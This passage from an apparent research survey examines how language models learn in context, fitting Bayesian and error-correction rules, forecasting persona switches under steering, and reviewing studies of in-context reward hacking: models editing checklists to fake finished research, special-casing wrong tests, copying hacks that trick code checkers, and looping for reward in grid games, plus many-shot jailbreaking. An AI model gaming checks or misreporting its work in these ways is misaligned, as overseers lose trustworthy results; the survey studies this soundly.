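| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Both versions of the eight-attempt log leave this Bayesian at 0.90. If the failures come first, the estimate drops to 0.21 and then recovers. If the successes come first, it stays at about 0.90 throughout, since the four failures only cancel the earlier successes. Another four failures would take it to 0.21, but a tester who stopped after eight attempts would see an agent that apparently didn't respond to failure.

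The sudden change requires a small number of distinct hypotheses, not just a strong prior. If the agent instead allowed for every possible success rate, with a prior equivalent to 90 successes and 10 failures, four failures would lower its estimate only from 0.90 to 0.87, and later ones would keep lowering it gradually. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a model with distinct hypotheses to language models that learn the structure of a graph from their context. In the fitted model, initial skepticism is a negative log-odds value, which evidence gradually offsets until the language model's behavior switches.

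### How far the lesson spreads

The accounts also disagree about whether feedback on a shortcut should affect other behavior. In the latent-concept account, a language model given a transcript of an agent's work would infer the concept behind the transcript, which could include the agent's character.

Suppose the prior gives a 2% chance that the transcript shows a corner-cutter and a 98% chance that it shows a careful agent. A corner-cutter would take a dubious shortcut 80% of the time and a careful agent 5% of the time. A corner-cutter would exaggerate its test results 50% of the time and a careful agent 2% of the time. One shortcut in the transcript raises the probability of a corner-cutter from 2% to 25%, and a second raises it to 84%. The probability of exaggerated results rises from 3% to 14% and then to 42%, even though the transcript contains no exaggeration.

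In value learning, change starts with the state and action that received the reward. It spreads when other situations share features with that one. For a linear value function with features φ, learning rate α and error δ, an update in state s changes the value of another state s′ by

αδ φ(s) · φ(s′)

If a success raises the shortcut's value by 0.25 and another action has a feature similarity of 0.3 to the shortcut, that action's value rises by 0.075. The value of an action that shares no features with the shortcut doesn't change.

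Under value learning, a failed shortcut lowers the value of similar actions. In the simple version of character inference above, a failed shortcut is as much evidence as a successful one that the agent cuts corners. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could keep the agent's actions the same, change only the outcomes, and then measure an unrelated behavior such as honesty about test results.

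Most of the evidence for spreading through character comes from training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that training on a response makes a model's assistant character more like someone who would give it. This would explain why training on insecure code can lead a model to express a desire to harm people, and why the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who show that examples in a prompt can shift the same internal "persona vectors" as training, so similar spreading within a context is plausible.

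Even in training, how far a behavior spreads depends on the setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after developers try to fix such training, some models behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave broadly when a question contains cues from the original training context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied models trained to reward hack, meaning to raise a score without doing the intended task, while playing a "Competitor" persona. The researchers first trained some of these models to respond the same way as Competitor and as the default assistant, which reduced a measure of how narrowly the reward hacking was confined from 34.6 points to 2.0. Value learning could produce similar patterns if its features included the persona or the context, so these results don't settle which account is right.

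### Different algorithms, same numbers

In the eight-attempt example, the Bayesian and the error-correction rule look like opposites. They are actually closely related. If V is the current estimate and r is the outcome, the error-correction rule is

V ← V + A(r − V)

where A is the learning rate. Psychologists call this the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It is also online gradient descent, because the squared error ½(r − V)² has a gradient of −(r − V), and a step of size A in the opposite direction gives exactly this update.

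The Bayesian with a uniform prior follows the same formula with a learning rate that falls. After n outcomes, its next update is

V ← V + (r − V)/(n + 3)

so it moves a third of the way toward the first outcome, a quarter of the way toward the second, and a tenth of the way toward the eighth. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about its own task, where a Rescorla-Wagner rule can compute the Bayesian estimate if it also counts trials.

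Ridge regression gives this estimate too. The value that minimizes

Σ(rᵢ − V)² + 2(V − 0.5)²

is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of successes. That is the uniform-prior estimate for every possible history. It is also the posterior mean for a different Bayesian, whose prior is a bell curve centered on 0.5 and who assumes normally distributed noise with twice the prior's variance. One full-batch gradient step from 0.5 gives the same answer again if its size is n/(n + 2).

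A Bayesian can also reproduce the error-correction rule's preference for recent evidence. Suppose it assumes that each outcome contains normal noise with a variance of 1, starts with a variance of 1 for the success rate, and expects that rate to drift between attempts by a random amount with a variance of 0.5. It will then move its estimate exactly halfway toward each outcome, because each observation halves its variance and the expected drift restores it. The final estimates are 0.06 and 0.94, so a strong response to recent outcomes doesn't rule out Bayesian inference.

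*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some transformers can detect when the process behind their data has changed and give less weight to obsolete evidence. Engineers also design Bayesian methods to favor recent evidence. A controller for language model agents in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) computes a ridge estimate with a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of old evidence at every step, treats the result as a posterior mean, and uses it for Thompson sampling. With a ridge penalty of 2, a forgetting factor of 0.5 and outcomes measured from 0.5, that estimate would match the error-correction rule exactly.

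An agent's choices are even less useful than its estimates for telling which algorithm it runs. An agent that applies error correction with a learning rate of 0.5 will always have an estimate above 0.5 after a success and below 0.5 after a failure. If it picks whichever method seems better, it will make the same next choice as a win-stay, lose-shift agent after any version of the log.

### Fitting rules to language models' choices

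Several studies have fitted learning rules to language models' choices. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared how well three rules fit the same choices by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both older models. The models chose between options A and B for 100 rounds and saw both payoffs each time. The recency rule picks whichever option paid more in the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the last choice if its payoff was positive and switches otherwise. The greedy rule picks the option with the higher average payoff so far.

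In one task, option A always yielded 0, while option B yielded 1 in 90% of rounds and −10 in the rest. When each prompt restated the full history, the recency rule and the win-stay, lose-shift rule each matched 98% of GPT-4o mini's choices. The task could hardly distinguish the two rules, because they disagree only after a round in which the agent chose A and B would have yielded −10. This happens in about one round in 100 for an agent following either rule.

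In another task, B lost 1 in 90% of rounds and paid 10 in the rest. Here the rules disagree often, because win-stay, lose-shift always leaves A after a payoff of 0. The best-fitting rule then depended on how the model received its history:

| GPT-4o mini's history | Choices matching recency | Choices matching win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Restated in every prompt | 76% | 44% |
| Earlier messages in a chat | 56% | 92% |

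The formats contained essentially the same information, so a label such as "uses recency" may describe how a model behaves in one format rather than in general.

Fitting only one rule is even riskier. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) fitted a Rescorla-Wagner rule to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and concluded that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. At the lowest-randomness setting, when both options gave a reward 25% of the time, DeepSeek and Gemini switched options after only 3% of losses.

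The fitted rule cannot easily produce such persistence. Its decisiveness parameter was at 5, the maximum the researchers allowed. If rewards count as 0 or 1, an option that is rewarded a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, and an untried one has a value of 0. The rule would then choose the familiar option only about 78% of the time. A separate tendency to repeat choices would explain the data more easily, and Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding one in future work.

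More flexible rules may also be harder to identify from an agent's choices. Schubert and colleagues found that a rule with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fit a language model's choices better than a rule with a single rate. To check whether such comparisons are reliable, researchers can generate choices from a known rule and see whether the fitting procedure identifies it. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* did this for a human learning task and found that separate rates for wins and losses may make the correct rule especially hard to recover.

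A rule can also predict choices well without being able to do the task. In a task where the better option changes partway through, people and models tend to choose the same option several times in a row. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) points out that a rule that only repeats earlier choices can therefore predict the next choice reasonably well. But such a rule would not respond to the change in rewards. Researchers should therefore also run the fitted rule on the task and check whether it produces the same learning curve as the people or models it was fitted to.

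### Experiments that would separate them

How an estimate changes with new evidence is often more informative than the estimate itself. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior estimates the probability of success at 0.5 after either one success in two attempts or 20 in 40. After another success, its estimate rises to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. A rule with a constant learning rate of 0.5 would move from 0.5 to 0.75 regardless of how much evidence came before.

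Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, applied this idea to nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old ones were worth. For an ideal Bayesian with a fixed success rate, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones in either form. For these models, the 64 old tosses were worth 20 to 53 new ones as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary.

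The result also depended on how the researchers measured the model's estimate. When Qwen3-8B predicted the next toss in a sequence, a record counted as only 3 to 7 observations whatever its length, roughly what a constant learning rate of 0.1 would produce. But when the same model stated how many heads it expected in 100 tosses, a record of 64 observations counted as 40. The model looks like a simple error-correction rule on the first measurement and more like a Bayesian on the second.

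Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the evidence again from the text each time instead of storing a count. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses. The old evidence was then worth 58 to 67 observations, whether it was presented as a summary or a record. Among newer proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

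*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that language models' updates on coin tosses are consistent with Bayes' rule and that most errors come from poor priors. The results above complicate this finding, because an update can look Bayesian in one format and be the wrong size in another.

The effect of order can be evidence against several accounts at once. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at different positions among neutral filler. In four of the model settings tested, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first. A fixed-rate Bayesian predicts no effect of position, and the error-correction rule with a constant learning rate predicts a larger change when the evidence comes later.

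Persistence requires a different test. In their button-pressing game, Guiomar and colleagues sometimes made buttons unavailable. An agent guided by its beliefs should then press the available button it considers most likely to be biased, while an agent that merely repeats itself has no such belief to guide it. They also fitted a memory parameter to measure whether a model favors early evidence, favors recent evidence, or weights all evidence equally. With extended reasoning, models usually weighted evidence more equally. The parameter was hard to estimate for models that chose almost at random.

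For the shortcut, the following experiments would separate the main possibilities:

| Experiment | Prediction of one account | Prediction of another |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the log | Fixed-rate Bayesian: same estimate | Error correction: estimate follows recent outcomes |
| Make the log eight times as long, with the same success rate | Fixed-rate Bayesian: new outcomes matter less | Constant learning rate: they matter as much as before |
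| Say credibly that the tool can't have changed | Bayesian expecting change: old evidence counts for more | Constant learning rate: no difference |
| Replace error messages with neutral ones | Copying: still repeats the shortcut | Learning from reward: no longer avoids it because of the errors |
| Make the shortcut unavailable once | Belief: picks the next most promising method | Persistence: no preference based on evidence |

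Ridge regression and the Bayesian estimate it matches give the same answer for every log of outcomes, so no log can distinguish them. Researchers would need another task where their answers differ, or an intervention on an internal quantity that only one of them uses, such as a running count of attempts.

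## Can a model of in-context learning forecast when behavior will switch?

A model of in-context learning can, to some extent, forecast when behavior will switch. An equation with four fitted numbers can predict how many examples it takes, on average, for a language model to adopt a behavior that its training discourages. Researchers have tested it mainly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using simple questions and examples that all support the same behavior. It is still unknown whether the equation would work for a single agent that reads mixed feedback.

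### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

A Bayesian learner that considers only two possibilities can seem unmoved by the first few pieces of evidence and then change its prediction quickly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply this idea to personas, such as a narcissistic character that a model wouldn't normally play. The model either answers as the persona would or it doesn't, and their equation gives the odds:

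log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The odds are the probability of the persona's answer divided by the probability of the other answer, and the logarithm is the natural one. The symbols on the right are:

- N, the number of examples in the prompt, all of which give the persona's answers.
- b, the log odds with no examples and no steering, which plays the part of the prior.
- γ, the strength of the evidence from the examples.
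- α, the rate at which further examples lose force. If α is 0, every example counts equally.
- m, the strength of the steering, which can be positive or negative.
- a, the change in the log odds from one unit of steering.

Take b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5 as illustrative values. The equation then gives these probabilities of the persona's answer:

| Examples | No steering | Steering that subtracts 1.5 |
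|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The crossover point is the number of examples at which the probability reaches one half. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 16 without steering and 25 with it. With no examples, the two versions of the model are almost impossible to tell apart, since both nearly always reject the persona. The difference shows up only as the examples accumulate.

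Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. To make the vector, Bigelow and colleagues collected activations from two contrasting sets of prompts, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They then multiplied the vector by a number m and added it to the activations at a single layer (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B).

The claim that steering changes the prior assumes that the network stores the persona's log odds as a linear function of the activation vector v, equal to w·v plus a constant. Adding m times the steering vector d then shifts the log odds by the same amount, m(w·d), for every prompt, as a change of prior would. Examples have a different effect because each one adds to the evidence from earlier ones.

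### How well the forecasts did

Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments used five sets of 1,000 questions that asked a model whether it would say a given statement. Three sets matched harmful personality traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and two matched forms of moral nihilism. In each set, the persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

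They put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new one. They tested 25 different numbers of questions at 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random prompts for each combination. For each model and persona, they fitted the equation's four constants to the resulting 725 averages. To test the equation, they left out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the others, and predicted the missing results.

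| Model | Correlation for behavior | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The equation also worked on a task with no persona, in which Llama had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news (0.96). It did less well on traits the model already tended to express, such as openness (0.87).

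These are good results, but the test was easier than forecasting a switch that hasn't happened yet. The equation was fitted to prompts of every length and tested on a held-out steering strength, usually one between strengths already measured. An overseer would more often have data on short prompts and want to forecast behavior on long ones. Correlation also doesn't detect errors of scale, so forecasts that were always double the true value would still have a correlation of 1. But Bigelow and colleagues report that the predicted crossover points line up with the observed boundary, which makes an error that large unlikely.

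The S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because the same equation could be fit as a logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples, without mentioning beliefs. The account makes a more specific prediction that the effects of steering and examples add in the log odds, so steering shifts the log odds by the same amount after 50 examples as after none. The close fit across the whole grid supports this.

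The equation holds only over a limited range of steering strengths, however. For Llama, that range was −3 to 3 on the harmful traits but only −1.5 to 1.5 on moral nihilism. Much stronger steering moved the answers toward 50–50, even after many examples. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Behavior that training has suppressed

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the harder kind of forecast. Their law also starts with a prior and updates it after each example. After n examples, the odds that the prompt shows a particular task are

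(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) · (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior weights of that task and the alternatives, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities they give to each example, and K measures how efficiently the model learns. The predicted probability of the next example is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by these odds.

They compared this law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. First they trained small transformers on artificial text like that of Xie and colleagues. In one test they fitted each law to the whole learning curve, and in another they fitted it to the first 5% and predicted the rest. They also fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average probability:

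| Law | Small models, whole curve | Small models, predicted from first 5% | Llama and Gemma, fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |

The Bayesian law was the best at predicting the rest of the curve from its beginning, which is what a forecast requires. This was partly because it was simple. A version with a separate probability for every pair of tasks was just as Bayesian but had the highest error, 18.2%. For Llama and Gemma, the differences between the laws were small and mostly not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

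They used the law to study the effects of training a model to avoid a behavior. Such training could lower the model's prior on the behavior or damage its knowledge of how to do it. In the small models, a little fine-tuning on one source of text greatly reduced the prior on the other sources but left most of the knowledge intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the other sources stayed suppressed. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one output over another, changed more of the knowledge, but it also weakened the model's knowledge of the source it was supposed to favor.

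In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of instruction tuning looked more like that of light fine-tuning. In the fitted law, the instruction-tuned model had a lower prior on harmful behavior than the base model, which delayed the switch, but it still adopted the behavior after enough examples. This is many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024.

How much a lower prior delays the switch depends on how evidence accumulates. Suppose a behavior has a prior of 1% and each example is twice as likely under it as under the alternatives. Under Arora and colleagues' law with K = 1, the behavior becomes the more likely explanation after 7 examples. Cutting the prior to 0.1% raises this to 10, and every further tenfold cut adds about three. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, later examples add less evidence. With the illustrative values above, a tenfold cut in the prior odds moves the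 crossover from 16 to 31 examples, and a second one moves it to 50.

### Why the curve can fit when strict tests fail

Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the martingale property, which every exact Bayesian must satisfy, but this doesn't contradict the good fits.

The equation isn't strictly Bayesian. A Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would count them all equally, so α would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier measurements had shown that models learn less from later examples. With the illustrative values, a learner that followed their equation would fail the martingale test. After 16 examples, it gives the persona's answer a probability of 0.50. If the next example fits the persona, the probability rises to 0.55. If it doesn't, their formula for the evidence lowers the probability to 0.37. The average is 0.46, but the test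 requires 0.50.

Averaging also hides errors. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.50, and a model gives 0.40 for the examples in one order and 0.60 in the other. The average is exactly right, but the model fails a test of whether its answer stays the same when the order changes. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random prompts, which would remove much of this variation, and they acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than individual results.

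Finally, small errors barely lower a model's score when researchers judge predictions by the probability assigned to what comes next. In the example with two orders, each wrong answer scores only 0.03 bits per prediction worse than the Bayesian answer. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured this gap for two Qwen2.5 models that had read 256 random zeros and ones. After a small adjustment to keep probabilities from being too close to zero, the gap was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion one. A model that gives a probability of 0.42 when the Bayesian answer is 0.50 has a gap of about 0.020 bits. Chlon and colleagues accept that the models fail exact tests, but argue that their predictions can still be almost as good as a Bayesian's.

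An error of eight percentage points hardly matters when forecasting an average score, but near a crossover point it could change which answer is predicted to be more likely.

### From an average prompt to a single agent

An average curve doesn't show how the model behaves on any one prompt. In the first table, the probability after nine examples is 0.18. This could mean that the model gives the persona's answer an 18% chance on every prompt, or that it has switched completely on 18 prompts in 100 and not at all on the rest. Someone watching a single agent would see a gradual change in the first case and a jump in the second, possibly long before or after the average crossover.

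The agent's current behavior isn't enough to fill this gap. According to the equation, a model that has read 16 examples and one that has read none but has been steered by +6 both give the persona's answer half the time. After one more example, the first would give it 55% of the time and the second 82%.

The equation also assumes that steering stays on. Li and colleagues tried steering only at the end of a record of coin tosses, before the model read anything further. This changed the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the effect remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen. When real tosses had produced the difference, 42% and 43% of it remained. A neutral passage of the same length didn't remove the effect of steering. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of steering lasted about as well as that of real evidence, so a brief intervention can act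 like a change of prior in one model but not another.

Most behavior also involves more than two possibilities. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the emotions in a story after every sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, so there was no single crossover point to predict. Steering the model toward sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. In a simpler setting, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, had a small Llama model predict random numbers whose average jumped from 300 to 700. The model's predicted average adjusted quickly, but its predictions stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens. A single log-odds value can't describe a model that has changed its best guess but is still unusually uncertain.

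The biggest gap in applying the model to agents is mixed feedback. Every example in the main experiments supported the same persona, but an agent's log contains both successes and failures. Bigelow and colleagues' derivation handles conflicting evidence by subtracting the examples against a concept from those for it. With the illustrative values, 20 examples for and 5 against would have the same effect as 9 that all agree. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and a net count would miss any effect of order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that language models can make different predictions when given the same observations in a different order, and that their confidence can fall and then recover as data accumulates. Bigelow and colleagues also didn't test learning from rewards.

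A switch can be harder to forecast in larger models. Bigelow and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama-3.1-70B and again got a correlation of 0.98, but this model began to match the personas after only a few examples. A forecast made from the start of the curve would have very little data before the switch.

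## How do language model agents change under feedback and pressure?

Language model agents can start gaming a score after reading feedback on their work. They can also drift from an assigned goal when messages push them away from it, or when they take over from an agent that has already drifted. Experiments have shown both without any change to a model's weights. These experiments are much weaker evidence of which learning algorithm the model runs in context, because several accounts usually predict the same change in behavior.

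### Four changes that look alike

Suppose an agent manages a fund and has instructions to minimize the carbon emissions of its investments. After weeks of complaints from investors about low returns, it buys shares in an oil company. Four different changes could lead to that purchase:

- Goal: the agent now picks whatever makes the most money, even when it is clear that the fund wants low emissions.
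- Belief about what is wanted: the agent still does what it takes the fund to want, but it has read the complaints as a sign that the fund now wants profit.
- Strategy: the agent still aims for low emissions but has a new plan, such as buying shares in order to vote for cleaner production.
- Imitation: the log already contains many purchases of oil shares, and the model continues the pattern.

("Goal" here means only the outcome that best predicts an agent's choices across different situations.)

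An experimenter can distinguish a change of belief, a change of strategy, imitation and a changed goal by varying one thing at a time. A clear message that the fund still wants low emissions should undo a change of belief. Evidence that the new plan doesn't work should undo a change of strategy. Replacing the log with a short summary of the same facts should weaken imitation. If the goal itself has changed, none of these three interventions should reverse it.

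The learning accounts don't match the items on this list one to one. Copying predicts imitation. Learning from reward, whether by TD errors or a simpler rule, mainly changes which actions an agent prefers, and that will often look like a new strategy. Bayesian inference can change an agent's belief about what is wanted, but the result may look more like a new goal if the model infers that the transcript shows a different kind of character.

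### Reward hacking without training

In-context reward hacking occurs when an agent uses feedback in its input to raise a measured score at the expense of the intended task, without any change to its weights. Pan, Jones and colleagues described two ways this happens in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). The agent can keep revising its output, which they call output refinement, or change its approach to the task, which they call policy refinement.

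A customer service agent that sees satisfaction ratings might revise its replies until they promise refunds the company doesn't offer. An agent that gets a "permission denied" error might find a way around the restriction. The first case may look like gradient descent on the rating, but an agent that tried random changes and kept whichever reply scored higher would end up with much the same replies. In the second case, the agent could have changed its strategy, or it could have taken the error for a technical fault rather than a prohibition. Telling the agent that the restriction is deliberate would help distinguish these two explanations.

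McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied what happens when a model reflects on repeated failures. They used tasks from Denison and colleagues in which only cheating earns a high reward. In one task, cheating meant editing a checklist to make it look as if the model had finished research it hadn't done. After each attempt, the model saw its reward and, if the reward was too low, a prompt to reflect on how to improve. Its earlier attempts and reflections stayed in the context.

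GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts at this task, but cheated in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. Three other OpenAI models of the time, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, cheated in just above 0% of single attempts and in as many as 97% of runs with reflection. Because a run continued until the model succeeded or ran out of attempts, the rate would rise somewhat even if the model learned nothing. But GPT-4o cheated in only 0.2% of single attempts, and at that rate it would cheat in about 2% of runs of ten independent attempts. Something in the context must have made cheating more likely.

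The reward could explain the change. Low scores are evidence against honest approaches, so a Bayesian learner would come to favor dishonest ones. A lose-shift rule, which switches approach after a low score, would also keep switching until an approach worked. The reflection prompt could have had a similar effect regardless of the score, because it repeatedly asks for something different. Giving some runs random rewards, and others the real rewards without the prompt, would separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompt.

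It is also unclear what changed in the models. Some wrote out a plan to deceive the user. Others tried to finish the missing research, even though they had been told it was too late. Their behavior is closer to a mistaken strategy than to dishonesty. Reflection alone never led a model to cheat on the most extreme task, in which it could rewrite its own reward function.

### Correct programs and wrong tests

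The 2024 models are several generations old, but newer ones can also go wrong when they respond to feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems and, after each attempt, showed them one test their program had failed. In 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. They judged the programs by separate hidden tests, which were all correct.

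All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising their programs. For most of them, the largest drop came right after the first round of feedback. Claude improved steadily when all the tests were correct, so revision itself didn't cause the decline.

Changing a correct program in response to a wrong test can be rational. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its program is correct, thinks that 2% of tests are wrong, and expects an incorrect program to fail this test half the time. After a failure, the probability that the program is correct should fall to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.05), or 26%, so the agent should look for a bug. Researchers could check whether the models trusted the tests for this kind of reason by telling them how many tests were wrong and seeing whether they revised their programs less.

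Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to help sort the bad edits into types, and its labels matched theirs on 47 of 50 examples. In most models, 40–70% of the bad edits solved a different problem from the one in the instructions, apparently because the model had concluded that it misread them. That is a change of belief about what is wanted. Adding a special case to return the wrong test's expected output looks more like a change of strategy, and it was much rarer in most models. But these labels describe the code, and the same edit could have more than one cause.

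GPT-5 and Claude also failed in different ways. GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test, then changed it back when it saw a correct one, while Claude's mistakes more often accumulated. GPT-5's switching looks like the error-correction rule with a high constant learning rate, in which the latest outcome dominates. Repeating all the earlier test results alongside the latest one would be a useful control. If GPT-5 then stopped switching, the cause would be how it weights old evidence rather than how much it relies on tests.

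Training affected how much the models relied on feedback. This table gives the number of bad edits in two small models before and after reinforcement learning on programming:

| Model | Before | After training with correct tests | After training that included wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

If every test in training is right, training gives a model no incentive to learn to question tests. In Bayesian terms, the model acquires a prior that tests are reliable, and including wrong tests in training, as in the last column, corrects that prior. A simple habit of obeying tests would respond to training in the same way. However, the version of Qwen trained with wrong tests did slightly worse on a separate benchmark of harder problems, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become too reluctant to act on feedback.

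### Hacks that spread between agents

An agent may also learn to cheat from other agents' work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they regularly tricked an automatic checker into passing wrong code. They then gave other models 3, 5 or 10 of the programs that had passed as references for a new task. A new program counted as a hack if it contained a known trick, passed the weak checker and failed a strict one. These are some of the results with a Qwen model as the source:

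| Model | 3 references | 5 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

References from comparison agents with only part of the source's training led to almost no hacks, so having a teammate's code in the prompt wasn't enough to cause hacking. Copying would explain why Claude Opus 4.7 hacked more often with more references, but not why a trick that resembled ordinary test setup generally spread more than one that looked out of place. The models may have mistakenly believed that the ordinary-looking trick was part of how the project ran its tests.

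Plans written in ordinary language could also spread hacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked on 13–20% of problems when the Qwen source was the planner, and on at most 1% when the planner was a model that hadn't learned to hack. Gemini may simply have been following the plan it was given.

Some models hacked more often after receiving feedback. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt. On tasks where that attempt failed and it received an error report, it went on to hack 14.5% of the time with three references and 24.9% with ten. A learner that tries the next available method when the first one fails would behave this way. But these tasks were also harder, so the error report may not be the only reason for the increase.

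In another experiment, each agent passed its successful programs to the next, and only the first had been trained to hack. Hu and colleagues show that when hacks are rare, their share among the successful programs changes from one agent to the next by a factor of about

R = kθ/u

where k is the number of references, θ is the probability that an agent hacks when exactly one of them is a hack, and u is the probability that it passes when none of them is. With five references and a θ of 0.1, R is 0.63 on easy tasks where u is 0.8, so the hacks die out. On harder tasks where u is 0.4, R is 1.25 and they spread. Honest solutions dilute the hacks, and harder tasks produce fewer of them.

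In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, hacks became more common, and comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive. A chain can adapt this way through selection, even if each agent only imitates and learns nothing itself. The checker keeps the programs that pass, and the next agent may more often copy the ones with convincing comments.

All the references had passed the checker, so the experiments don't show whether the agents were imitating them or learning what succeeds. Labeling the same programs as rejected would distinguish the two. The hacks would still spread if the agents were copying, but would mostly stop if they were learning from reward.

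### Rewards that don't match the task

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used a simpler setting: nine small grid games from earlier AI safety research, converted to text. In some games, the reward the agent observed differed from a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but didn't explain the goal, and the agent had a history of only four steps.

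In a boat race, the designers wanted the agent to complete laps, but it earned reward for stepping onto certain tiles. GPT-5-mini sometimes moved back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward, and in one example it continued after noting this in its reasoning. GPT-5-mini's average hidden score was 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4.

GPT-5-mini also earned less of the observed reward, 9.4 against 24.1, so it wasn't very good at maximizing the score. Its loop looks more like win-stay, or a greedy rule that settles on the first action that earns reward. But even a sophisticated learner might look shortsighted with only four steps of history. Repeating the test with a full history would show how much of the behavior came from the learner and how much from the short history.

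Ambiguity about the task is another possible cause. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a version without extended reasoning, that the goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The reasoning version scored 48.4 without being told the goal, so they conclude that ambiguity isn't the main problem. But telling the Instruct version the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two. They didn't include GPT-5-mini, the model in their example of the loop, in this comparison.

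An agent's score can be misleading about its goals. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the highest possible hidden score in a game that tests whether an agent avoids being shut down, because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

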